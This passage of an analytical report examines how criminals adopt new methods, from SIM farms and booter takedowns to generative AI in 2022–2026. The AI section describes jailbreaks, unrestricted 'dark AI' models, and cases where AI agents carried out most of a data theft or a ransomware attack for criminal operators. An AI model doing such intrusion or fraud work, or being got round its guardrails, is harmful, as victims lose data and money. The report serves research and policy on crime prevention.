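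That claim is believable but uncertain, because most of the people interviewed would never have seen the financial accounts. In an example that also uses invented figures, a worker sends 20 replies to each of 100 people a shift, and an AI model costs 1.5 cents a reply. Over 30 shifts a month, the model would cost $900, close to the $1,000 assumed for a captive worker, while a model at a tenth of the price would cost only $90. On these figures, cheap labour could have held back automation with the best models of 2025, but probably not with much cheaper ones, if those were persuasive enough.

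Syndicates had other reasons to keep human workers. An operation that has already paid for its dormitories and guards saves little by replacing a few workers with software. When a victim may be worth $50,000, keeping their trust matters more than saving a few dollars on each conversation. That fits the insiders' accounts that syndicates gave the last stage to their most skilled staff because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

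If cheap labour discourages automation, anything that makes workers scarcer should encourage it. Cambodia began a crackdown on the compounds in July 2025, but Amnesty International found that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of 86 sites (AsiaOne, *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns*, 2026). *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes operators rebuilding on a smaller scale in other countries and recruiting experienced workers on Telegram. One advertisement from October 2026 offered a "model" in Pakistan $4,000 to $5,000 a month for 12-hour night shifts. An analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements says the models appear in video calls with victims, so their pay is weak evidence of what ordinary chat workers earn. But a small site that cannot hold people captive has to pay them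 something, which increases the savings from using a chatbot instead.

### Phone numbers by the million

Messaging apps and social networks usually ask for a phone number before they open an account, and they close accounts that contact too many strangers. Someone who wants to reach a million people therefore needs many phone numbers. The Latvian SIM-box network sold access to them. Its customers' 49 million accounts come to over 1,200 for each of its 40,000 active cards, so the network must have used each number on many sites, gone through far more cards than the police found, or both.

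The phone numbers came from more than 80 countries, which let fraudsters pass as locals almost anywhere. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists over 1,700 victims in Austria and at least 1,500 in Latvia. Fraudsters posed as buyers of second-hand goods, or as victims' children who had lost their phones and urgently needed money. Some called Russian-speaking victims and claimed to be police officers. Even with 49 million accounts available, they still needed an accomplice with forged identification to collect the money in person.

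CyberScoop reports losses of about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia, or roughly $1,800 per known victim. There were about 15,000 accounts for each known victim. The true number per victim must be lower, because the service had customers in other countries and many victims never go to the police. Even so, most of the accounts probably earned nothing.

This infrastructure is physical, unlike a leaked program. According to Europol, criminal associates travel to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk with little or no registration, then carry them to the buildings that house the boxes. Offenders elsewhere use the farms remotely. Police can seize the hardware, as the US Secret Service did in September 2025 when it took more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 cards from sites around New York. Europol also reports growing use of SMS blasters, which imitate a phone mast and text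 every phone within range. A blaster bypasses the phone company, but somebody has to take it to where the victims are.

Few fraudsters have enough work to keep 40,000 SIM cards in use, but hundreds of them together can do so by renting from one supplier, as small farmers did with the reaper.

### When a scam stops growing

A method reaches saturation when competition, wary victims or scarce resources stop it from growing. Zeus ran short of money mules, and Mirai ran short of vulnerable devices. Scams mostly run short of victims. Each scammer who finds a victim leaves fewer for the rest, and people who have lost money or heard about a scam from a friend become harder to fool.

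In Herley's model this lowers d, the share of viable victims. With the other figures from the example unchanged, the point at which the scam stops paying depends on what a fruitless reply costs:

| Cost of a fruitless reply | Share of viable victims needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $0.10 | 1 in 1 million |

A scammer who spends $5 on labour for each reply makes $50,000 from a million emails if one person in 10,000 is viable, but nothing if only one in 20,000 is. A rival with cheaper labour can still profit at much lower rates. The number of victims can also fall faster than the share of viable people, because a scammer has to be choosier about whom to pursue when viable people are rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in that share cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

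Once replies cost very little, the cost of sending messages limits the scale of the crime. If a text message costs one cent and a viable victim yields $1,000, the sender needs one such victim in every 100,000 recipients to cover the texts.

Some volunteers waste scammers' time with long, pointless conversations. If they doubled the number of fruitless replies in the example, the break-even cost would fall from $10 to $5. That would hurt a scammer who pays people to answer, but would hardly affect one who automates the replies.

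Mass contact also attracts defences because so many people see it. Mail servers refused about three quarters of Storm's pharmacy emails, and Gmail put fewer than one in 10,000 of the test messages in the inbox. When a leading blacklist added an infected computer after it had started spamming, the listing typically came within an hour and a half. The United States received the most spam and had the lowest response rate of any country, while India and Pakistan had some of the highest. The researchers thought better filters and better-informed users lowered response rates in some countries, since tastes in pills and postcards could not explain the differences.

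Phone companies can have a similar effect. In 2021 one American operation made more than five billion robocalls in three months, mostly about car warranties. After the Federal Communications Commission ordered phone companies to block its traffic in 2022, such calls fell by 99%.

Scam compounds are harder to stop because they find people on dating sites and social media, then quickly move the conversation to an encrypted app. The original platform sees only an ordinary chat between two strangers. Compounds can also escape a saturated market by changing languages, and they now target people across Asia, Europe and North America. They may have moved abroad because victims closer to home had become scarce or wary, though police pressure could also explain the move.

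The industry as a whole shows little sign of having reached its limit. In July 2026 the UN's migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the scam centres, according to The Straits Times. Operators who were running out of victims would have little reason to bring in more workers, though some of the newcomers may have replaced people who had escaped or whom the police had freed.

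## Policing and security measures as a spur or a brake

When American phone companies blocked one robocall operation in 2022, car-warranty calls almost stopped. Other defences have had less clear-cut results, because offenders who lost one method took up another they had neglected. In the adoption formula, a defence can make the old method less profitable, which raises the gain from switching. It can also make the new method more expensive or riskier. Chip cards mostly made the old method less profitable, while police raids on criminal services had some of both effects.

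### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip produces a new code each time. British banks began issuing chip cards that required a PIN in 2003, and by February 2006 shoppers generally had to enter it. Neither the chip nor the PIN protected purchases by phone or online, where buyers gave only the details printed on the card.

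APACS, then the British payments industry's association, published these losses, here rounded to millions of pounds:

| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, post and online purchases | 151 | 213 | 328 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 115 | 69 | 54 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 73 | 15 | 10 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 32 | 47 |
| Total | 505 | 427 | 610 |

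Fraud with lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell steeply, while fraud that didn't require the physical card more than doubled. Counterfeiting fell at first but recovered because British cards still had a magnetic stripe that worked in countries without chip readers. Losses abroad rose from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008.

Online fraud would have grown even without chip cards. According to APACS, British online shopping grew almost twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, while fraud committed without the physical card grew 4.5-fold. The United States offers a better test of whether chip cards pushed fraud online, because online shopping was already well established there when card networks made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud in October 2015. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while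 remote fraud rose 34%, from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online retail sales grew by about 15% that year.

Fraudsters had little to learn because forums had been selling stolen card numbers for more than a decade. Many had not changed earlier because they had no reason to, like the attackers who kept using an old exploit until victims updated their software.

### Codes that expire

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, often a short-lived code sent to the user's phone. A thief with only the password cannot log in, so a phishing kit that stores passwords for later use loses most of its value.

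German banks had long required a one-time code for each transfer, and around 2011 many were replacing printed lists of codes with text messages. Germany's federal police counted 6,422 cases of phishing in online banking in 2011 and 3,440 in 2012. The count rose to 4,096 in 2013 and 6,984 in 2014, as offenders adopted malware that could get around the new procedures. By 2016 it had fallen to 2,175, probably because banks had tightened their procedures again. These are only the cases that victims reported, but they suggest that offenders needed about two years to find a substitute, whereas card fraudsters already had one.

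Two-factor authentication prevents many account takeovers. Google turned it on for more than 150 million users in 2021 and reported that takeovers of their accounts fell by half. An earlier Google study found that texted codes blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Tools that captured codes were therefore most useful to offenders willing to work on one victim at a time.

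Suppliers soon sold tools for getting around one-time passwords. A British website called OTP Agency charged from £30 a week for automated calls that tricked bank customers into revealing their codes. According to the National Crime Agency, its subscribers targeted more than 12,500 people between September 2019 and March 2021. Newer phishing kits pass the code to the real website as the victim types it. Microsoft, which sells protection against these attacks, reported in 2024 that they had risen by 146% in a year. Europol now lists tools that bypass one-time passwords among the ordinary goods sold on specialized dark web markets, alongside bank accounts and card data.

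### What booter takedowns achieved

The best measurements of policing's effect come from studies of booters, which are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks are easier to measure because decoy computers that look useful to attackers can count many of them every week.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and the time of year. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted, each close in time to a police action or a related event. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used the same kind of model on two later waves of seizures. Their data came from two networks of decoys, alerts from a security company's customers, and the attack totals that booters publish about themselves.

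| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
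| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

The first five rows probably overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues started from the drops and then looked for events to explain them, so the rows leave out actions that changed nothing. For example, a British court sentenced the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, to two years in April 2017, and no drop followed. The 2022 figure is an upper limit, because two of the four sources also showed a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there had been no takedown.

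Differences between countries make it more likely that the police caused the drops in attacks. After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany but did not change significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands they rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

An advertising campaign had one of the clearest effects. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

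### Shorter lives and higher costs

Police seized 48 booters in December 2022, and 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. They usually kept almost the same name but drew 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before. The seizure had removed the less committed operators and given the others practice at recovering. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned. Nine of these had been through the first seizure too, and their operators typically had a newly registered domain working within an hour.

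The number of attacks recovered, although the seized sites did not. The two largest booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks) survived both waves of seizures, and new small ones opened. Those two accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported.

A seizure raises an operator's costs even when the site returns the next day, because customers have to register again and often want compensation for the lost time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a booter costs $2,000 in money and labor to set up and publicize, then clears $500 a month. It makes a $4,000 profit if it lasts a year but only breaks even if police close it after four months. Each closure also adds to the tedious work that Collier and colleagues found already drives booter staff away. After the 2022 seizures, two operators publicly gave up and either offered their domains and code for sale or looked for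 freelance programming work.

When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, it sped up the operators' move to Bitcoin. But at the booter vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Learning to use it was evidently too much trouble for teenagers who wanted to knock rivals out of video games. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

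DDoS-for-hire services have survived a decade of police crackdowns. In April 2026, police from 21 countries took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 but was still large when American authorities seized it in September 2026. Security experts credited it with more than 550,000 users, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. Some administrators also return after a seizure. Polish police arrested four in 2025, and several of them had run sites that American authorities had seized earlier, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

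### Drug markets that move

Dark web markets have gone through the same cycle with more money at stake. In June 2025, police closed Archetyp, a drug market that had over 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million since 2020. Two other large markets, Abacus and MGM Grand, shut down soon afterwards. Europol thinks their administrators may have disappeared with customers' money rather than wait for the police.

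A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings, while Archetyp had offered about 17,000. By the end of November BlackOps had 63,979, a rise of 53%. A new market could not have built up that many listings from scratch, so sellers must have brought their catalogues with them. Listings do not measure sales, though, and one seller may post the same goods on several sites. Europol also reports that markets now close too soon to attract many users, and that mistrust is widespread.

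Sellers learned how to move to other sites in 2013, after the FBI closed Silk Road that October. Ladegaard (2020) studied the aftermath in *Open Secrecy*. Some sellers lost good reviews they had spent more than two years earning. They could open accounts elsewhere, but so could impostors using their names.

Sellers who moved to new markets after Silk Road's closure had to prove their identity, which they could do with the encryption program PGP. A seller can sign a message with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of that private key wrote it. The technique dated from the 1990s, and Silk Road users had discussed it in 2011, but most had thought it enough to confirm a seller's identity by asking the market's staff or messaging the seller there. In the week after the closure, Silk Road's forum had 104 signed messages a day, compared with about 8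 predicted by Ladegaard's model, which was fitted to earlier posts. The forum of its only established rival had 30 a day, compared with a prediction of fewer than one. The numbers fell within weeks, since sellers had to prove their identity only once at each new market, and jumped again after later closures.

This is the best evidence that pressure can speed up adoption, because the tool's price and difficulty had not changed. Ladegaard accepts that users might eventually have adopted signing without the FBI. But they had known about it for more than two years, and the surge came within days.

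Trade also survived the FBI's closure of Silk Road 2, the successor to Silk Road, in November 2014. Sellers on Agora and Evolution then took in about $19 million a month between them, compared with about $7.5 million a month on Silk Road in 2013. Of 573 sellers active on Silk Road 2 in its last weeks, 388 continued under the same name on one or both of those markets. Collier and colleagues summarize a separate study of the operation that closed Silk Road 2, which found fewer active dealers for about two months but no lasting effect.

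Ladegaard describes an orderly trade and Europol reports mistrust, but they cover different years. By 2025, markets had been closing and taking their customers' money for years. A PGP key lets a seller carry a reputation from site to site, but it doesn't protect a buyer who has to leave money in escrow at a new market. Repeated closures therefore hurt the markets more than the established sellers.

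### When pressure speeds adoption

Pressure seems to speed up adoption when a working substitute already exists and users can agree on it. Online card fraud met both conditions easily, because a fraudster could switch without waiting for anyone else. German bank thieves had to wait for a substitute. Silk Road's sellers had PGP, and the market's forum, which stayed online for months after the FBI seized the market, gave them a place to agree on using it. Customers of closed encrypted-phone networks also moved together.

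Pressure slows adoption where users cannot find each other. The closure of HackForums' booter section removed no booters, but it suppressed attacks for 13 weeks, over four times as long as the closure of the largest booter. Customers had lost the place where they compared services. Three quarters of the visitors to the sites seized in December 2022 and May 2023 tried only one of them, and a leading directory of booters had shut down soon after the first seizures. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. These attracted only about 7,000 visits in two months, but according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the aim was to make customers wonder whether the next site belonged to the police.

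These conditions come from a few cases, and explanations are easy to find after the event. The HackForums comparison is the most useful because both closures happened in the same trade within two years, though other arrests that autumn may have prolonged the effect of the first closure.

Critics say takedowns only move crime around, which criminologists call displacement. Over a period of years, much of the evidence supports them. British card fraud was higher in 2008 than before chip cards, and booter attacks have recovered after every takedown. The decoys used to count those attacks may miss part of the recovery. After March 2019 they recorded a roughly level number of attacks while booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues think booters had moved to botnets, whose attacks the decoys cannot detect.

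Over several weeks, however, displacement is far from complete, since total attacks fell. Some customers gave up, and others moved to smaller booters, which stopped working properly under the extra load. After the December 2022 seizures, one decoy network recorded about 20,000 fewer attacks a week, or at most 120,000 over six weeks, and less if Christmas explains part of the drop. Police can repeat the seizures, but the second wave came less than five months later and had no measurable effect on the remaining operators.

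## Criminal use of generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Generative AI reached criminals as a finished product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, needed no installation, was free to try and took instructions in ordinary language. Traffickers had waited about seventeen years for encryption that was nearly as easy to use. But the sellers of encrypted phones wanted traffickers as customers, while OpenAI and its competitors tried to keep criminals out. They trained their models to refuse harmful requests, filtered questions and answers, and watched accounts for signs of abuse. These measures, known as guardrails, deliberately made the products harder to use for some criminal purposes, though they remained easy to use for others.

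Criminals have adopted AI unevenly. Spammers began using it to write within months, while beginners who hoped it would make them hackers mostly got little from it. AI-assisted programming became normal among cybercriminals only in 2026. By that summer, a few experienced data thieves were using AI to carry out most of a break-in.

### Two readings of the forums

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of the underground's use of AI. They searched the CrimeBB archive for threads containing any of 13 terms, including "LLM", "Claude" and ordinary words such as "model". They excluded threads from before November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

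There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers took three samples: 300 threads drawn at random across forums and dates, another 300 drawn across subjects that a computer program had identified, and the threads on AI-assisted coding that a language model had picked out. Two researchers analysed all of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 of the threads. The extension added about 11,000 threads a month, up from about 2,600 before. Interest in AI probably rose, but the archive may also have grown, and a thread counted even if it mentioned one of the terms only once.

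Dupont and colleagues read far fewer discussions, but some came from invitation-only forums. They started with 12,707 threads from a search tool run by Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company where one of them works. They discarded most of these, including long lists of free tools and discussions of AI-made pornography, and kept 163 conversations on 21 forums between January and July 2025. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They rated 32% of the conversations as technically expert and 40% as showing no more than ordinary chatbot use.

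Dupont and colleagues sorted the messages partly by Rogers's stages in deciding whether to adopt an innovation. They concluded that in early 2025 criminal use of AI was still a matter of experiment and curiosity. A small core of innovators was trying it out but had not reached the critical mass at which others would follow.

### The failure of "dark AI"

In 2023 sellers began advertising "dark AI" on the forums. These chatbots would supposedly answer any request, and some had supposedly been trained on malware and hacking guides. WormGPT and FraudGPT attracted a lot of press coverage, and security companies used the threat in their marketing.

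Hughes and colleagues found a lot of excitement about dark AI products but very little use. Most posts were requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, or complaints that the chatbot could not write working code without expert help. They found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used one to learn to hack or to build a tool. People who claimed to have developed one much-publicized product later wrote that it was only ChatGPT without the restrictions. Discussion of dark AI declined from early 2024.

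Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 conversations, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT came up most often, with 13 mentions. Members dismissed several products as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots, meaning that someone had bypassed the model's guardrails. One member compared an announcement to "an AI-generated press release for vaporware". Google's analysts found that Xanthorox, one of the newer products, also relied on commercial models, according to a summary of their *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

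Crime kits succeeded because they let buyers use tools they could not have used otherwise. Dark AI services charged for chatbots, which were already easy to use, and the sellers could read their customers' questions. Some forum members feared that sellers would steal whatever their customers had stolen, or that the services were a trap.

Dark AI is still on sale. In 2026, Europol described the dark web as an important hub for AI models with their restrictions removed. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon reported much the same that July in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. But neither gave figures on how much these models are used, and buyers had found many earlier products worthless.

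### What guardrails cost offenders

Forum members had some early success jailbreaking ordinary chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues found that frustration was widespread from late 2024. Jailbreaks that worked were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many members turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, but found that these were slower and less capable and needed expensive hardware.

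Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails help even when determined people can get round them, because the extra trouble prevents crime at scale. Someone who wants one forbidden answer may eventually get it, but automating thousands of conversations requires access that will still work next week. In the adoption formula, guardrails make learning a recurring effort instead of a one-time one. A trafficker who had mastered PGP could go on using it for years, while a jailbreak might stop working within days.

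Monitoring is also a risk. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues read generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, cooperated with the police. One advised others to imagine they were sitting in a police station every time they opened a chat. Dupont and colleagues call such deterrents "change retardants", a term that also covers rumours, fear of betrayal and well-publicized failures. They suggest that police could strengthen these deterrents, for instance by flooding the markets with bogus AI tools.

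Fake nude images give a rough idea of what guardrails on a popular product prevent. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 per picture of a real woman, which suggests that customers could not easily make their own. In early 2026 the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualized pictures of real people with very few restrictions, and they made so many that critics called for a ban on the platform. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking the prices of such services, since a higher price would suggest guardrails were working.

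The forum evidence is mostly complaints, and someone with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the evidence is stronger on beginners than on skilled offenders. The obstacles to criminal use can also shift. Both studies found a trade in cheap or stolen accounts for mainstream chatbots, and one seller asked $80 for a subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

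People running low-paying online schemes took up AI most readily. Spam websites earn very little from each visitor, so their owners had always depended on automation. Language models let them fill hundreds of pages with text, though they still did a lot of editing by hand.

From 2024 many complained of falling income, because Google was putting AI summaries above its search results and some people were asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by producing more pages, which further reduced the return on each one. Some then tried to get chatbots to recommend their products, and people with large networks of fake accounts were well placed to do so.

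Some romance scammers used AI to try to hold more conversations at once, while others used cloned voices and generated pictures to make a few conversations more convincing. In early 2025, one scammer claimed to answer victims in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to appear on live video with a false face.

Few seem to have made much money this way. Members believed AI had also reduced the supply of victims, because lonely people were turning to chatbots for company and everyone had become more suspicious of automated messages. One member advised a seller of sexual chat to advertise that the woman involved was real, and to charge more. Herley's model would predict such complaints as a scam nears saturation.

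### Fraud by organized groups

The AI companies' reports give a better view of larger operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described an organized crime scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that was fitting AI into its existing routines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests into ChatGPT themselves and left other conversations to an automated chatbot.

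The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of accounts probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city long associated with scam compounds. Staff used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to victims and make images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it to run the workplace, with some recording workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. A few conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

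The Poipet network had apparently adopted AI without giving up forced labour. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that captive workers were still cheaper than full automation. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

Suppliers have also begun to offer fraudsters ready-made AI tools. Anthropic (2025) reported that AI models powered a romance scam bot and services that created synthetic identities. Europol says fraud networks use AI to write scripts for call centre staff, and increasingly use voice bots to screen victims before a human takes over. Screening is an obvious task to automate because, by Herley's arithmetic, time spent on people who never pay reduces a scam's profit.

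In its 2025 assessment of serious and organized crime, Europol warned that autonomous AI might one day allow criminal networks run entirely by machines. Its 2026 forecast was more specific. It expected AI that plans and acts on its own to raise the threat from online fraud to unprecedented levels, though it still called such AI "a developing driver" of crime. Europol gives no figures for how many groups currently use AI.

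Faked voices and video have produced the largest known losses:

| Date | Victim | What the fraudsters faked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A British energy company | A phone call from the head of its parent company | €220,000 |
| January 2024 | The engineering company Arup, in Hong Kong | A video meeting with its finance chief and other colleagues | $25.6 million |
| Up to October 2024 | Men in several Asian countries | Video calls with attractive women | $46 million |
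| February 2025 | The Italian businessman Massimo Moratti | Phone calls from Italy's defence minister | Nearly €1 million, which police later froze |
| March 2025 | A company in Singapore | A video meeting with its executives | $499,000, later recovered |

The figures come from police, victims and, for 2019, the company's insurer. Nobody recovered the software in the 2019 case, so the caller may have been a good mimic. An Arup employee doubted the first message, but the video meeting removed the doubt. Deepfakes are useful to this kind of fraudster mainly because they defeat the check a careful employee would make.

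Fraudsters who imitate executives often don't need a deepfake. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to business email fraud, which needs only a convincing message. The romance scam in the table is better evidence of adoption than the Arup case, because the 27 people Hong Kong police arrested had apparently been using face-swapping software routinely.

### Programming and break-ins

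Until the end of 2025, forum members who praised AI for programming could usually program already. They used it for routine tasks, often in lawful jobs or hobbies, instead of searching the web for help. They said users had to know what to ask for and how to recognize a wrong answer. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts than with AI, because the scripts already worked.

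In January 2026 the forums began to take up "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. The software industry took it up at about the same time, and Claude was the favourite tool in both groups. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of vibe coding. People who could program worked faster, but so did their competitors, and members reported falling prices for software work. Many threads came from people who had finished a program with AI's help and then could not make money from it, so a shortage of code had evidently not been holding these businesses back.

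In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

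Anthropic designed that rating itself. It adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted, so it measures concern rather than successful crime. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts whose activity they knew in some detail.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the newest cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more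 than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. The operators often gave Anthropic's model Claude a general goal without understanding the systems they had entered.

AI seems mainly to have replaced the colleagues that skilled criminals would otherwise have needed, much as rented ransomware did for Scattered Spider. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, and one suspected affiliate had built a system that searched 1.8 million phone apps for exposed passwords. Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals, which CyberScoop reported as the end of the state hackers' advantage in skill. The cases support the claim about labour better than the one about skill.

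Criminals steal AI access, which is good evidence that they value it. ShinyHunters affiliates who found a victim's AI credentials used them to run further attacks at the victim's expense. Another group sold cheap access to a model it falsely claimed was Claude, and stole its customers' logins. A Russian-speaking extortionist who had attacked hotel booking platforms then went after about thirty companies in the AI industry in four days. The extortionist wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. The only misuse Anthropic found of its strongest models was one case of copying a model's abilities.

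In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware with AI built into it, having previously used AI only to save time. By May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use. It also reported the group's first discovery of an exploit, which it believed a criminal had developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw. The criminal planned to attack many targets at once, and the group thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Criminals have traditionally reused exploits developed by researchers and spies. This one case weakens the assumption that they lack the resources to develop their own, though it does not end the pattern.

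### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues describe two extreme outcomes and call the more dramatic one the "Stand-Alone Complex". Suppliers would sell a complete set of AI agents to do the work that crime-as-a-service now divides among many specialists, so one person could run the whole business. Some human labour would remain, because the agents would be unreliable and defenders would keep changing their methods. The new operators would also compete for the same servers, infected computers and victims, as the Mirai operators did.

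The milder outcome is "vibercrime", in which offenders adopt AI piecemeal and the business keeps much the same structure. Skilled people become somewhat more productive, though they have to check the AI's work. A gang may need fewer programmers. Beginners flood the market with fragile programs that they do not understand and cannot repair.

The forums were much closer to vibercrime in July 2026. Members used agents mostly for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues saw signs of the other scenario only among people already running large bot networks. They think AI may eventually affect cybercrime most by causing layoffs that push skilled programmers into fraud.

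A July 2026 case that security researchers named JadePuffer looks more like the Stand-Alone Complex. According to the security company Sysdig, one person used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, noted that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address in the ransom demand. The attack also damaged the victim's files beyond recovery. A gang can't run a ransomware business if it can't receive ransoms or restore files, so JadePuffer is a case of first use rather than adoption.

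Other July cases were less ambitious but probably more useful to the offenders. The security company Sygnia found that a lone hacker had used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally take weeks. The methods were well known, and AI only made them faster. Elastic, another security company, found a bank fraud campaign in Mexico that relied partly on malware written by AI.

### Why the sources disagree

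Forum researchers and AI companies mostly observe different people. Someone who asks strangers for help on an open forum usually has no experienced colleagues, while a ShinyHunters affiliate has contacts to ask and good reason not to reveal what works. Dupont and colleagues reached some closed forums, but members there may also keep their best knowledge to themselves, and some posters were probably undercover analysts.

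Some of the disagreement also reflects real change over time, because the sources cover different periods. The study by Dupont and colleagues ends in July 2025, before AI coding tools became widely used, while Anthropic's latest cases run to August 2026. Hughes and colleagues also saw this change in their later data.

AI companies see what people do with their models, which is better evidence than what people say on forums, but they rarely learn whether a crime succeeded. OpenAI could see a scammer translate a message without knowing whether the victim paid. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Nobody knows how many offenders use AI, so none of these sources show what share of them a striking case represents.

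AI companies also have a commercial interest in publishing misuse reports, because doing so shows that they are vigilant and advertises how capable their models are. Such reports can also embarrass the company, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented its cases, though it may overstate what they mean. Dupont and colleagues got their data from a company that sells threat intelligence and still reached a sceptical conclusion, which makes that conclusion more credible. Collier, who co-wrote the larger forum study, has argued for years that cybercrime is dull and unoriginal. That view has held up well, but it may make researchers slow to recognize an exception.

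The two sides' advice differs less than their findings. Hughes and colleagues tell officials "don't panic", and Burkart, whose company sells protection against ransomware, used the same words to Axios.

### Thresholds crossed by late 2026

Criminals use AI in different ways, and each use has its own cost and adoption threshold. The dates below are approximate, and those for 2026 rest on only a few sources.

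| Use of AI | Who has adopted it | Since about | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating | Spammers and scammers of all sizes | 2023 | Too few victims, and wary ones |
| Faked voices and video | Some professional fraud groups | 2024 | The work needed for each victim |
| Screening victims by voice bot | Some fraud call centres | 2025 | The supply of people to close the deal |
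| Routine programming | Offenders who can already program | 2026 | Finding a way to make money from the program |
| Most of a break-in | A few experienced data-theft groups | 2026 | Access to strong models, and victims who will pay |
| A whole profitable crime run by a beginner | Nobody, as far as is known | – | Reliability, trust and cash-out |

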